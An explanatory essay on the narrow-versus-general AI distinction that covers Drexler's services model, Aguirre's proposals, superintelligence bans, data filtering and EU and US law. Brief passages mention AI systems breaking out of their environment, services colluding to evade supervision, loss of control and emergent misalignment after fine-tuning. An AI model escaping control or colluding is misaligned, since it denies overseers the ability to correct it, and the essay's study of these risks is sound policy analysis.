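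Suppose a hospital wants software for a new kind of scanner. One service would work out what the hospital needs, asking about anything unclear. Others would suggest designs, then build and test the software, and another would collect feedback and prepare upgrades. Each finishes a limited job and passes on the result. The hospital gets a stable product that reads scans and contains none of the services that built it. If AI can do every step, the collection can produce a service for almost any task, although no single service can do everything. Drexler's slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, equate this automated service development with general intelligence.

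Drexler would limit each system's task without limiting its knowledge. A superhuman translation system might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate, and each job would end when the translation was finished. He expects developers who optimise hard for quality and efficiency to end up with a system that only translates.

Drexler calls his model mostly a description of how AI develops and partly a recommendation. The description is now only partly accurate. Companies use AI to build AI, and they still train a model before they release it, but their leading products are general-purpose agents, so the same model can translate text and write software.

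### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most dangerous systems are those that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks or complex actions with little oversight. Generality means doing many tasks, including some that developers didn't train the system for, and learning new ones. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general. Autonomy and generality are also among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions.

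Aguirre, a physicist, proposes rules that become stricter as a system gains more of these properties:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
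| Above the computing caps | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aguirre would ban outright only systems above two computing caps, and only until countries agreed to lift them, although he writes of closing the gates to AGI. The caps are 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

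Aguirre relies on liability to discourage the rest. Developers of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could show they had been careless. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive, well below the computing caps or provably safe. Aguirre expects that most companies would then wait to build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

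By Aguirre's definitions, AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality, while Astra is probably strong in all three. He also allows that narrow systems can be dangerous, such as the toxicity model that generated designs for nerve agents. He suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

### Bans that leave room for specialised systems

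*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, presented it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's four conditions. AI systems must not improve other AI systems, be able to break out of their environment, be "unbounded", or have superhuman general intelligence. Only the last condition is about breadth. A program that only designed better neural networks would be very narrow, but it would break the first condition.

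The critique calls these conditions costly and likely to be unpopular. Miotti and his colleagues answered a similar complaint by saying that the ban on AI improving AI covers only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, which they consider a very small share of AI activity. A reader pointed out that developers find the parameters of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system this way.

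A public statement of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The statement doesn't restrict specialised tools or general-purpose models short of superintelligence, and it gives no test for when a model has become superintelligent.

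The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, even above the ban's threshold. The United States or China could veto any exemption.

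| Proposal | Where it draws the line | Specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Bounded tasks instead of open-ended agents; no legal limit | The basis of the whole model |
| Aguirre | Approval for systems with all three properties; a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Lighter rules and ordinary liability |
| *A Narrow Path* | Four conditions, one of them on general intelligence | Allowed if they meet the other three conditions |
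| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Not restricted |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10²² FLOP; a ban above 10²⁴ | Possible exemptions for driving, medicine and other safe uses |

Aguirre's computing limit is 1,000 times the draft treaty's. He puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is one-fiftieth of his cap but 20 times the treaty's. His plan would therefore allow a company to repeat that training run, while the treaty would forbid it.

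### Whether narrow AI would be enough

All of these plans assume that people can get most of what they want from AI without the systems the plans restrict. AlphaFold is the best evidence for this. Biologists have used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and according to Aguirre it needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

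The best evidence against keeping AI narrow comes from mathematics in 2026, when general-purpose models produced new results. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that gave a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. A formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), published on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Claude also writes software and drafts contracts. Astra, another general-purpose model, improved a result on prime numbers.

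The two problems differ in ways that may explain this. AlphaFold's developers had a large public collection of protein structures to train on and a clear way to score each prediction. An open problem in mathematics has no known solution to train on, and the useful idea may come from a distant field, so it may help that general-purpose models are trained on text from many fields.

Supporters of narrow AI can reply that using a general model doesn't prove one was necessary. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A prover that outputs only formal proofs would be easy to supervise, because a simple program can check each one. But no specialised prover has matched the results of 2026, and companies have little reason to spend as much on one as on models they can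 sell more widely.

Aguirre's main answer is that people can supply the generality. He argues that physicists don't need an artificial physicist because they already know physics and can use powerful tools. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. That is one economist's guess, but the plans would still leave a great deal of AI in use.

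Aguirre adds that waiting is the safer mistake, because people who wait for AGI can still build it later, whereas people who lose control of it may not get another chance. He admits that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". The argument is strong if the danger is extinction, but weaker for someone who thinks the danger is small, since the delay does nothing for people who die of a curable disease in the meantime.

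### Whether narrow systems would stay narrow

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reason for doubt in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool in this sense only gives information or advice, and people decide what to do with it. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools in two ways:

1. Agents are better at acting. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that trades for itself.
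2. Agents are also better at thinking. Choosing which data to learn from, when to look something up, which software to use and how long to work on a problem are all actions, so a system that learns to act well can learn and reason better too.

Anyone who keeps to tools therefore falls behind a competitor who doesn't. Events since 2016 support Gwern. Developers now train their leading models to search, run code and work for hours, and these abilities account for much of the models' usefulness. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) similarly predicted that, without effective regulation, a messy series of small improvements would blur the line between narrow AI and AGI.

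Drexler's model contains a partial answer to Gwern's second point. Choosing data and running experiments happen mostly during development, and the finished product needn't be able to do either. For example, a company can gather experience from thousands of driverless cars, train a better driving system and send it to every car, without any car redesigning itself. But this doesn't help with choices a system has to make during a task, such as whether to look up a missing fact.

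Drexler also argues that agents that redesign themselves would add little value, since services could already do whatever people wanted done. Even if that is true for a whole economy, it may not be true for an individual owner. Someone who wants an agent to make as much money as it can, with as little supervision as possible, has a reason to build one whatever services already exist.

Aguirre instead wants the law to change companies' incentives. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage. Under strict liability, the expected cost is $20 million a year, so the tool is the better investment. But if the company has only $500 million to lose, its own expected loss is at most $5 million a year, and the agent becomes the better investment. Aguirre would therefore also make executives personally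 liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

He concedes that the three properties are hard to keep separate, because pushing one very far tends to raise the others. It may be especially hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

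People could also create a general system by connecting narrow ones. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which extends Drexler's model to large language models, presents general intelligence as a property of "flexible systems of services". Critics can fairly ask whether such a system is still narrow. One service might propose molecules, a second predict their toxicity and a third plan how to make them. Each could pass its own tests while the three together helped someone make a poison. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as services are added, since 50 services form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

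Drexler replies that a system made of parts is easier to supervise than a single agent. People can inspect what services send each other, limit the information each one has, and have some services check others. He argues that collusion between services would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Aguirre likewise accepts combinations that are general and highly capable as a whole, provided people can follow and control how the parts work together. Both approaches require checking, which takes time and money, so the pressure Gwern describes applies here too. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need further study.

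### Whether anyone can verify the limits

A treaty that restricts general systems needs a way to recognise them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would limit the computation used in training instead, which inspectors can measure because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

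Their draft requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own one. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

Computation is a poor measure of breadth, though. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early general-purpose model, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the level the draft treaty would ban. A large driving system could exceed that level while doing only one job, so the treaty needs exemptions. Those exemptions could let general models through, because developers can build a driving system on one. In 2024 Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model it had built on Google's general-purpose Gemini.

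Better methods would also make limits on computation less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ in less than three years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, may have provided about two years' worth of progress by itself.

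Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps as methods improve, but admits that the caps will become harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that superintelligence would be worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

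Testing abilities directly is easier for some systems than for others. Inspectors can see that AlphaFold outputs only protein structures, so they don't need to test whether it can write a phishing email. A model that outputs text has no such limit, and tests can cover only a sample of its uses, so inspectors can't conclude much from finding nothing forbidden. Even the categories are open to dispute. Aguirre gives MuZero as an example of strong generality, though each MuZero player that DeepMind trained can play only one game.

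The draft treaty offers a more promising check for medium-sized training runs. Developers would have to show inspectors all the training code and data before starting a run. Inspectors could easily tell a run that used only labelled X-rays from one that used most of the internet. The check would work well for systems built from scratch for one task, but less well for a medical assistant that has to read and write ordinary language.

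### Removing dangerous knowledge from a general model

A more modest approach is to keep a model general but leave out the knowledge that would make it most dangerous. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched the training text for terms associated with biological weapons, then used a model to judge which of the flagged documents to remove. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

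The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training. This resistance matters for models anyone can download, because users can retrain them and no company can monitor how they are used.

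The main weakness is that a filtered model can still read and reason about dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example by attaching a document or connecting the model to a search engine. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect guide to whether a model would help somebody make a weapon.

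A follow-up suggests that filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and their largest models would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of medical knowledge as they would without filtering.

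Evo 2, the DNA model mentioned earlier, is a reason for caution, since further training restored some of what its developers had left out. Supporters of filtering can answer that a safeguard needn't be permanent to be useful. Collecting specialised data and retraining a model is more work for an attacker than wording a question cleverly, and developers can combine filtering with other defences.

Filtering works well against dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as how to make a particular virus more infectious, but much less well against hacking. Astra finds flaws in software because it is very good at programming, and removing everything that contributes to that skill would also remove one of the main reasons people pay for the model.

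## How the label has shaped official expectations and law

Officials once used the distinction between narrow and general AI mainly to decide which risks could wait. Lawmakers now use a related distinction, between task-specific and general-purpose AI, to decide what duties each company has. They made the change after general-purpose models arrived, because older policies had assumed AI would stay narrow until it matched people at everything.

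### The 2016 White House report

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the last months of the Obama administration, separates narrow from general AI in the usual way, and counts translation and self-driving vehicles as narrow. The Council saw a "broad chasm" between the two and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

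1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Whether or not the fears about it are justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term.
3. Those things are to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already poses, and to fund research on its longer-term capabilities.
4. So fear of general AI should not be the main driver of policy.

The Council based the first premise on the opinion of industry experts and on history. Researchers had spent decades trying to reach general AI by extending narrow systems and had made little headway. Each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, so there was no single solution to extend. The Council also warned against inferring broad ability from success at one task. It recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within a decade, when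 in fact it took four decades.

The Council's evidence was less reassuring than its conclusion. The report's covering letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match people's broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. It cites a review of past technology forecasts too, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. The review gives reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction, including the Council's.

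The second premise matters more, because if the right policies are the same either way, the date of general AI makes no difference. Someone who expected it to arrive in 2020 could then have accepted the Council's advice.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016) wrote that he thought the report was far too cautious. The report notes that many people compare the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating the impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

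European officials drew the same line between narrow and general AI. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote that the systems then in use were narrow AI. *What is AI?*, the opening chapter of the Norwegian Government's January 2020 national AI strategy, describes AGI as "still a long way" off and calls everything else "weak AI" or "narrow AI". It adds that a system designed for a narrow area can still be powerful, which many popular explainers leave out.

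### How the forecast looks in 2026

The Council's forecast runs until 2036, and whether it has already failed depends on how one defines AGI. The report's list of milestones is a fairer test. Officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI might be approaching, and the answers fell into three groups.

| Sign of progress | Example in the report | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
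| One system copes with broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Models do this for many kinds of computer work, though not for housework |
| One method replaces several | A single method for applications that used to need different ones | Largely reached: one kind of model translates, writes software and describes pictures |
| Learning carries over to new tasks | A model trained to translate English into Spanish quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry | Reached: a single language model does all of these |

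The researchers whom the officials consulted had therefore named good signs to look for. The Council was wrong to use only two categories. It was right that extending a chess program or a spam filter would not bring anyone much closer to AGI. But developers instead trained one model on text about almost everything, and the result was neither narrow nor able to match people at every task. A government waiting for AGI had no reason to prepare for such a model.

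The premise that the same policies are right either way has held up only in part. Better computer security and research on testing are useful whatever AI turns out to do, but other measures make sense only for very capable general-purpose models. California, for example, now asks the largest AI developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models, which nobody would ask of a bank with a credit-scoring model. The report discusses regulation product by product, with self-driving cars and drones as its main examples. That approach suits task-specific systems, whose makers know what they are for.

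The Council recommended that the government monitor progress towards the milestones and update the list as expert opinion changed. It also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. Officials who followed this advice would have had some warning of later advances.

It is hard to tell how much the word "narrow" contributed to these expectations. Experts were also telling the officials that AGI was decades away, so the officials might have set AGI aside whatever they called existing systems. Experiments can separate the effect of a word from the effect of the accompanying evidence.

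### Whether the words change people's judgement

*Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments on the names for software that makes or supports decisions. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated whatever it brought to mind.

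The choice of term explained 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18 percent in how competent it seemed and 14 percent in how controllable. People thought of "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the alternatives, and as less controllable than a computer or even a robot. Some of this is unsurprising because the terms mean different things. For example, almost everyone has used a computer, but few people have knowingly used a sophisticated statistical model.

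The same people also judged how well the system would do compared with a human on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and assessing job interviews. The term made no significant difference to these judgements. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have hidden an effect by leading people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

The second experiment is closer to a real decision. Each of 622 people read a short story about a worker. In one version, a system assigned him a machine part to check, and in the other it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Within each version, the researchers changed only the name of the system, or replaced it with a human manager. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". They also rated the algorithm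 and the statistical model as fairer. The term did not affect their answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just.

The effects varied by task. Among the names for software, "sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings when the system evaluated Chris and the worst when it assigned his work. The name could also change a study's result. For assigning work, people trusted the manager significantly more than "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm", but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot".

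Two preregistered studies in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found that people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot".

Another experiment found almost no effect of wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American participants seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and half described the same facts without it. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether it is good for society. The analysis included 815 people who had passed a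 reading test.

Human-like wording had little or no effect on participants' opinions. Another group's views changed substantially after they read articles about the dangers of AI, so fixed opinions don't explain why the wording had so little effect. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still build up over years of exposure.

The results are compatible if a name matters most when people know little else about a system. Langer's participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name, while Hou's had several pages of information. If names do have this effect, "narrow" is more likely to mislead someone who reads one line about a product than an official with a long briefing.

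None of these experiments compared the labels "narrow" and "general". Hou's texts covered one general-purpose technology and one task-specific one, but the researchers varied the human-like language, not those labels. Researchers could test the labels' effect simply and directly by giving everyone the same description of a model and its test results, calling it "narrow AI" for half of them and "general-purpose AI" for the rest, and asking how much checking it needs before a hospital uses it.

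In law, a word can matter even if it changes nobody's opinion, because a definition decides which companies have to comply.

### The EU AI Act: from purposes to models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most commercial AI was task-specific. The draft sorted systems mainly by their "intended purpose", meaning the use their provider had in mind. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants or scoring credit, would have to manage risks, document the training data and arrange for human oversight, while the provider of a spam filter would not.

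This works when one company builds a system for one purpose. But suppose a company offers a language model for any lawful use, and an employer uses it to rank applicants. The company never intended the model for hiring, so its model isn't high-risk. Under the draft, the employer would take on the provider's duties by giving the system a new purpose. The employer would then have to document training data it had never seen and correct faults in a model it couldn't change.

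Governments and legislators spent two years on this problem. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the talks between member states, proposed that general-purpose systems should not fall under the Act merely because someone put them on the market. A year later, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states instead wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the makers of "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, and that codes of conduct would be better for the models. The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023.

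The final Act keeps the high-risk categories and adds a second set of duties covering general-purpose AI models. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider markets it. It must also be a model that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

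This definition does not require a model to match people, act autonomously or have a mind, so legislators could regulate ChatGPT without deciding whether it was an AGI. The provider of a model must give the companies that build on it the information they need, which deals with part of the employer's problem.

"Significant generality" is vague, however, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it would interpret the term. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The usual estimate for training a language model is:

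*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Two of Meta's Llama 2 models show how arbitrary such a line can be. They have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Meta trained each on about 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP for the smaller model and 1.6 × 10²³ for the larger, so they fall on opposite sides of the line. Yet they are the same kind of system. Both can hold a conversation, summarise a document and write simple programs, though the larger model does these things better.

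The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP of training computation only as an indicator, so it can also exclude models that exceed this figure but have narrow abilities. Its examples include models that can only transcribe speech, play chess or video games, or model the weather. This avoids a weakness of the treaty proposals that rely on computation alone.

According to Sadeddine and colleagues, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeded a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then do more risk analysis and testing and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it.

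The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of its digital omnibus package, but left the definition and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. Under the proposal, the rules based on purpose, which came first in the draft, would be the last to take effect. Most duties for high-risk systems would be delayed from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

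### Where a model ends and a system begins

The Act gives different duties to the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it, so applying it requires deciding where the model ends and the system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term, but only 43 for models. Regulators often define a model only by its relation to a system, or define a type such as "general-purpose AI model" without first defining "AI model".

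Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. In a Chinese case about obscene output from an app called AlienChat, the court blamed the app's developers rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the other parts of the system had elicited the obscene output. The distinction was less helpful when Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but these did not change the model's parameters, where the data may have remained.

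Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the model itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if it modifies an existing one using more than about a third of the original training computation. Very few customers would use that much. But in experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the original computation changed GPT-4o's behaviour broadly. A threshold based on computation will therefore miss some changes that use little computation but matter a great deal.

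### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad set of data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

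New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (bill A6453-B) in June 2025. The bill had no similar condition about generality. It covered any AI model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), whereas California allows 15 days.

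| Rule | Words about generality | Training computation | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | "Significant generality" and a wide range of tasks | 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU: systemic risk | The same | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | The Commission can also designate models |
| California's SB 53 | Broad data, general output and a wide range of tasks | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
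| New York's bill, June 2025 | None | 10²⁶ operations | Computing cost above $100 million, with a separate test for models trained on another's outputs |

In both states, the computing threshold is mainly what limits the rules to general-purpose models. Only developers of such models have had a reason to use that much computing power for training, so California's three conditions rarely affect which models are covered at present. They would matter if a company trained a model above the threshold that could only drive cars, which New York's original bill would have covered but California's law would not.

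The thresholds also show little agreement about where danger begins. If Aguirre's estimate of GPT-4's training computation is right, the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, but California would call it a frontier model only if its training had used five times as much computation.

All four rules miss some narrow systems that could do serious harm. The toxicity model that proposed nerve agents needed far too little computation to qualify. Evo 2, the DNA model, used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the Commission's indicator, but it probably falls outside the guidelines because it produces genetic sequences rather than ordinary language. These laws were not meant to cover every dangerous tool, and other laws restrict chemical and biological weapons. Still, a biology model that isn't "general-purpose" in law may be dangerous.

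### Rules written for the wrong kind of AI

The EU Act separates the two kinds of AI, but many American bills do not. Wang and colleagues cite New York's A6453-B as one example of the confusion. The bill defines AI as technology that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which would include a credit-scoring model, but its provisions on the theft of a model's parameters are clearly aimed at generative AI. The mismatch may do little damage, because the computing threshold, rather than the definition of AI, limits where the bill's duties apply.

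New Mexico's HB 60, a 2025 bill, defines AI to include systems that generate content, but its disclosure requirements suit a credit-scoring model better than a language model. It would require disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets" and the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender could comply for a credit-scoring model by naming the company that supplied the records and listing factors such as income and missed payments. A language model learns from text by millions of people, and no comparable list of factors explains why it wrote a particular sentence.

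Wang and colleagues trace such problems to four differences between the two kinds of AI:

- **Range of uses.** Software for hiring, lending and choosing tenants makes decisions about people, so similar rules on discrimination and explanation suit all of it. The same general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and suggest code, which raise separate concerns about suitable content, confidentiality and security.
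- **Evaluation.** Rules that require testing before release assume a known task, and a general-purpose model lacks the clear target and bounded scope that make such tests informative. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it.
- **New areas of law.** Generated text, images and voices raise questions about copyright, defamation and fraud, and some models could help people make weapons. Each subject has its own legal tests and its own experts.
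- **More companies.** A lender and its software supplier often design a credit-scoring system together. A general-purpose model may pass from its developer to a company that fine-tunes it, then to another that builds it into a product, and then to the business that uses the product.

The last difference makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Courts usually limit liability to harm that someone could have foreseen, and the original developer can't foresee every use. Under American law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier had a substantial role in fitting it into the product. A court can examine a faulty brake separately from the car, but nobody can cleanly separate an original model from the changes another company made by fine-tuning it. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that the original developers should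 escape responsibility, because there are few of them, they have great market power and they still control the most important components.

### Whether to regulate models or uses

Wang and colleagues argue that lawmakers should usually regulate what people do with AI and the consequences. A rule against discrimination in hiring can apply to a spreadsheet, a task-specific program or a language model, and it stays relevant when developers invent something new. Rules about models in general have to ignore the details that make each use risky. They can only rely on technical features such as size and computation, so they are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

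Technical rules also encourage evasion. European law on genetically modified crops, for example, targets plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed companies responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. These methods fall outside the rules but can produce similar commercial traits, with risks that may be as great or greater. In AI, a computing threshold could cover a harmless climate model but miss a program that spreads misinformation using little computation. The threshold also becomes outdated as better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability.

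Supporters of rules on the model itself can reply that some harms are too serious to rely on punishment afterwards. Punishing someone for using AI to release a virus doesn't help the people who catch it, and somebody planning such an attack is already willing to break the law. The developer is a known company that can test the model and restrict it before release. Training computation is easy to measure, and rules that apply only above a high threshold of it affect only a few firms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and compare the case with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities directly because an accident could be irreversible.

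The companies that use a model are also often unable to make it safe. The voluntary guidance by Barrett and colleagues suggests that each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has substantially better information or abilities than others in the chain. Only the developer can change how it trains the original model or check it for dangerous abilities before anyone else has access. The hospital is better placed to find out whether the model misreads its forms. On this principle, both need duties. Rules on uses alone would leave out the developer, which has the most control over the model.

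Another argument for rules on models applies when many industries rely on the same one. A fault in that model could cause errors in both hospitals and banks, and the regulators, each seeing only the errors in their own industry, might not notice the shared cause.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because Wang and colleagues would allow technical rules under three conditions. Regulating uses must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the rule's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks. SB 53 arguably meets these conditions, since it concerns catastrophic harm, applies its heaviest duties only to very large companies and mainly requires them to publish plans and report incidents. A law that used the same threshold to prevent discrimination in hiring would not meet them, because lawmakers can regulate hiring directly and a biased hiring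 program may need very little computation.

Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look beyond AI to the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. A biological weapon, for example, requires an idea, a genetic sequence, materials, a laboratory, time to test the result and a way to spread it. Regulators should find out which steps are difficult, which existing rules depend on that difficulty and whether AI is removing it. A model could combine several steps into one, suggest unregulated ingredients or make the work faster. If the model mainly makes knowledge easier to get, checks on laboratories and DNA orders can still stop an attacker. These checks also work against someone using a narrow biology model that no law on general-purpose AI covers.

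Regulators have fewer such checks on hacking. An attacker can carry out every step on ordinary computers, without rare material or a licensed laboratory. Software makers can fix flaws and companies can protect their networks, but a model that finds flaws faster than people repair them weakens those defences. The case for regulating the model itself is therefore stronger for a system like Astra than for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice, even though both count as general-purpose under the law.
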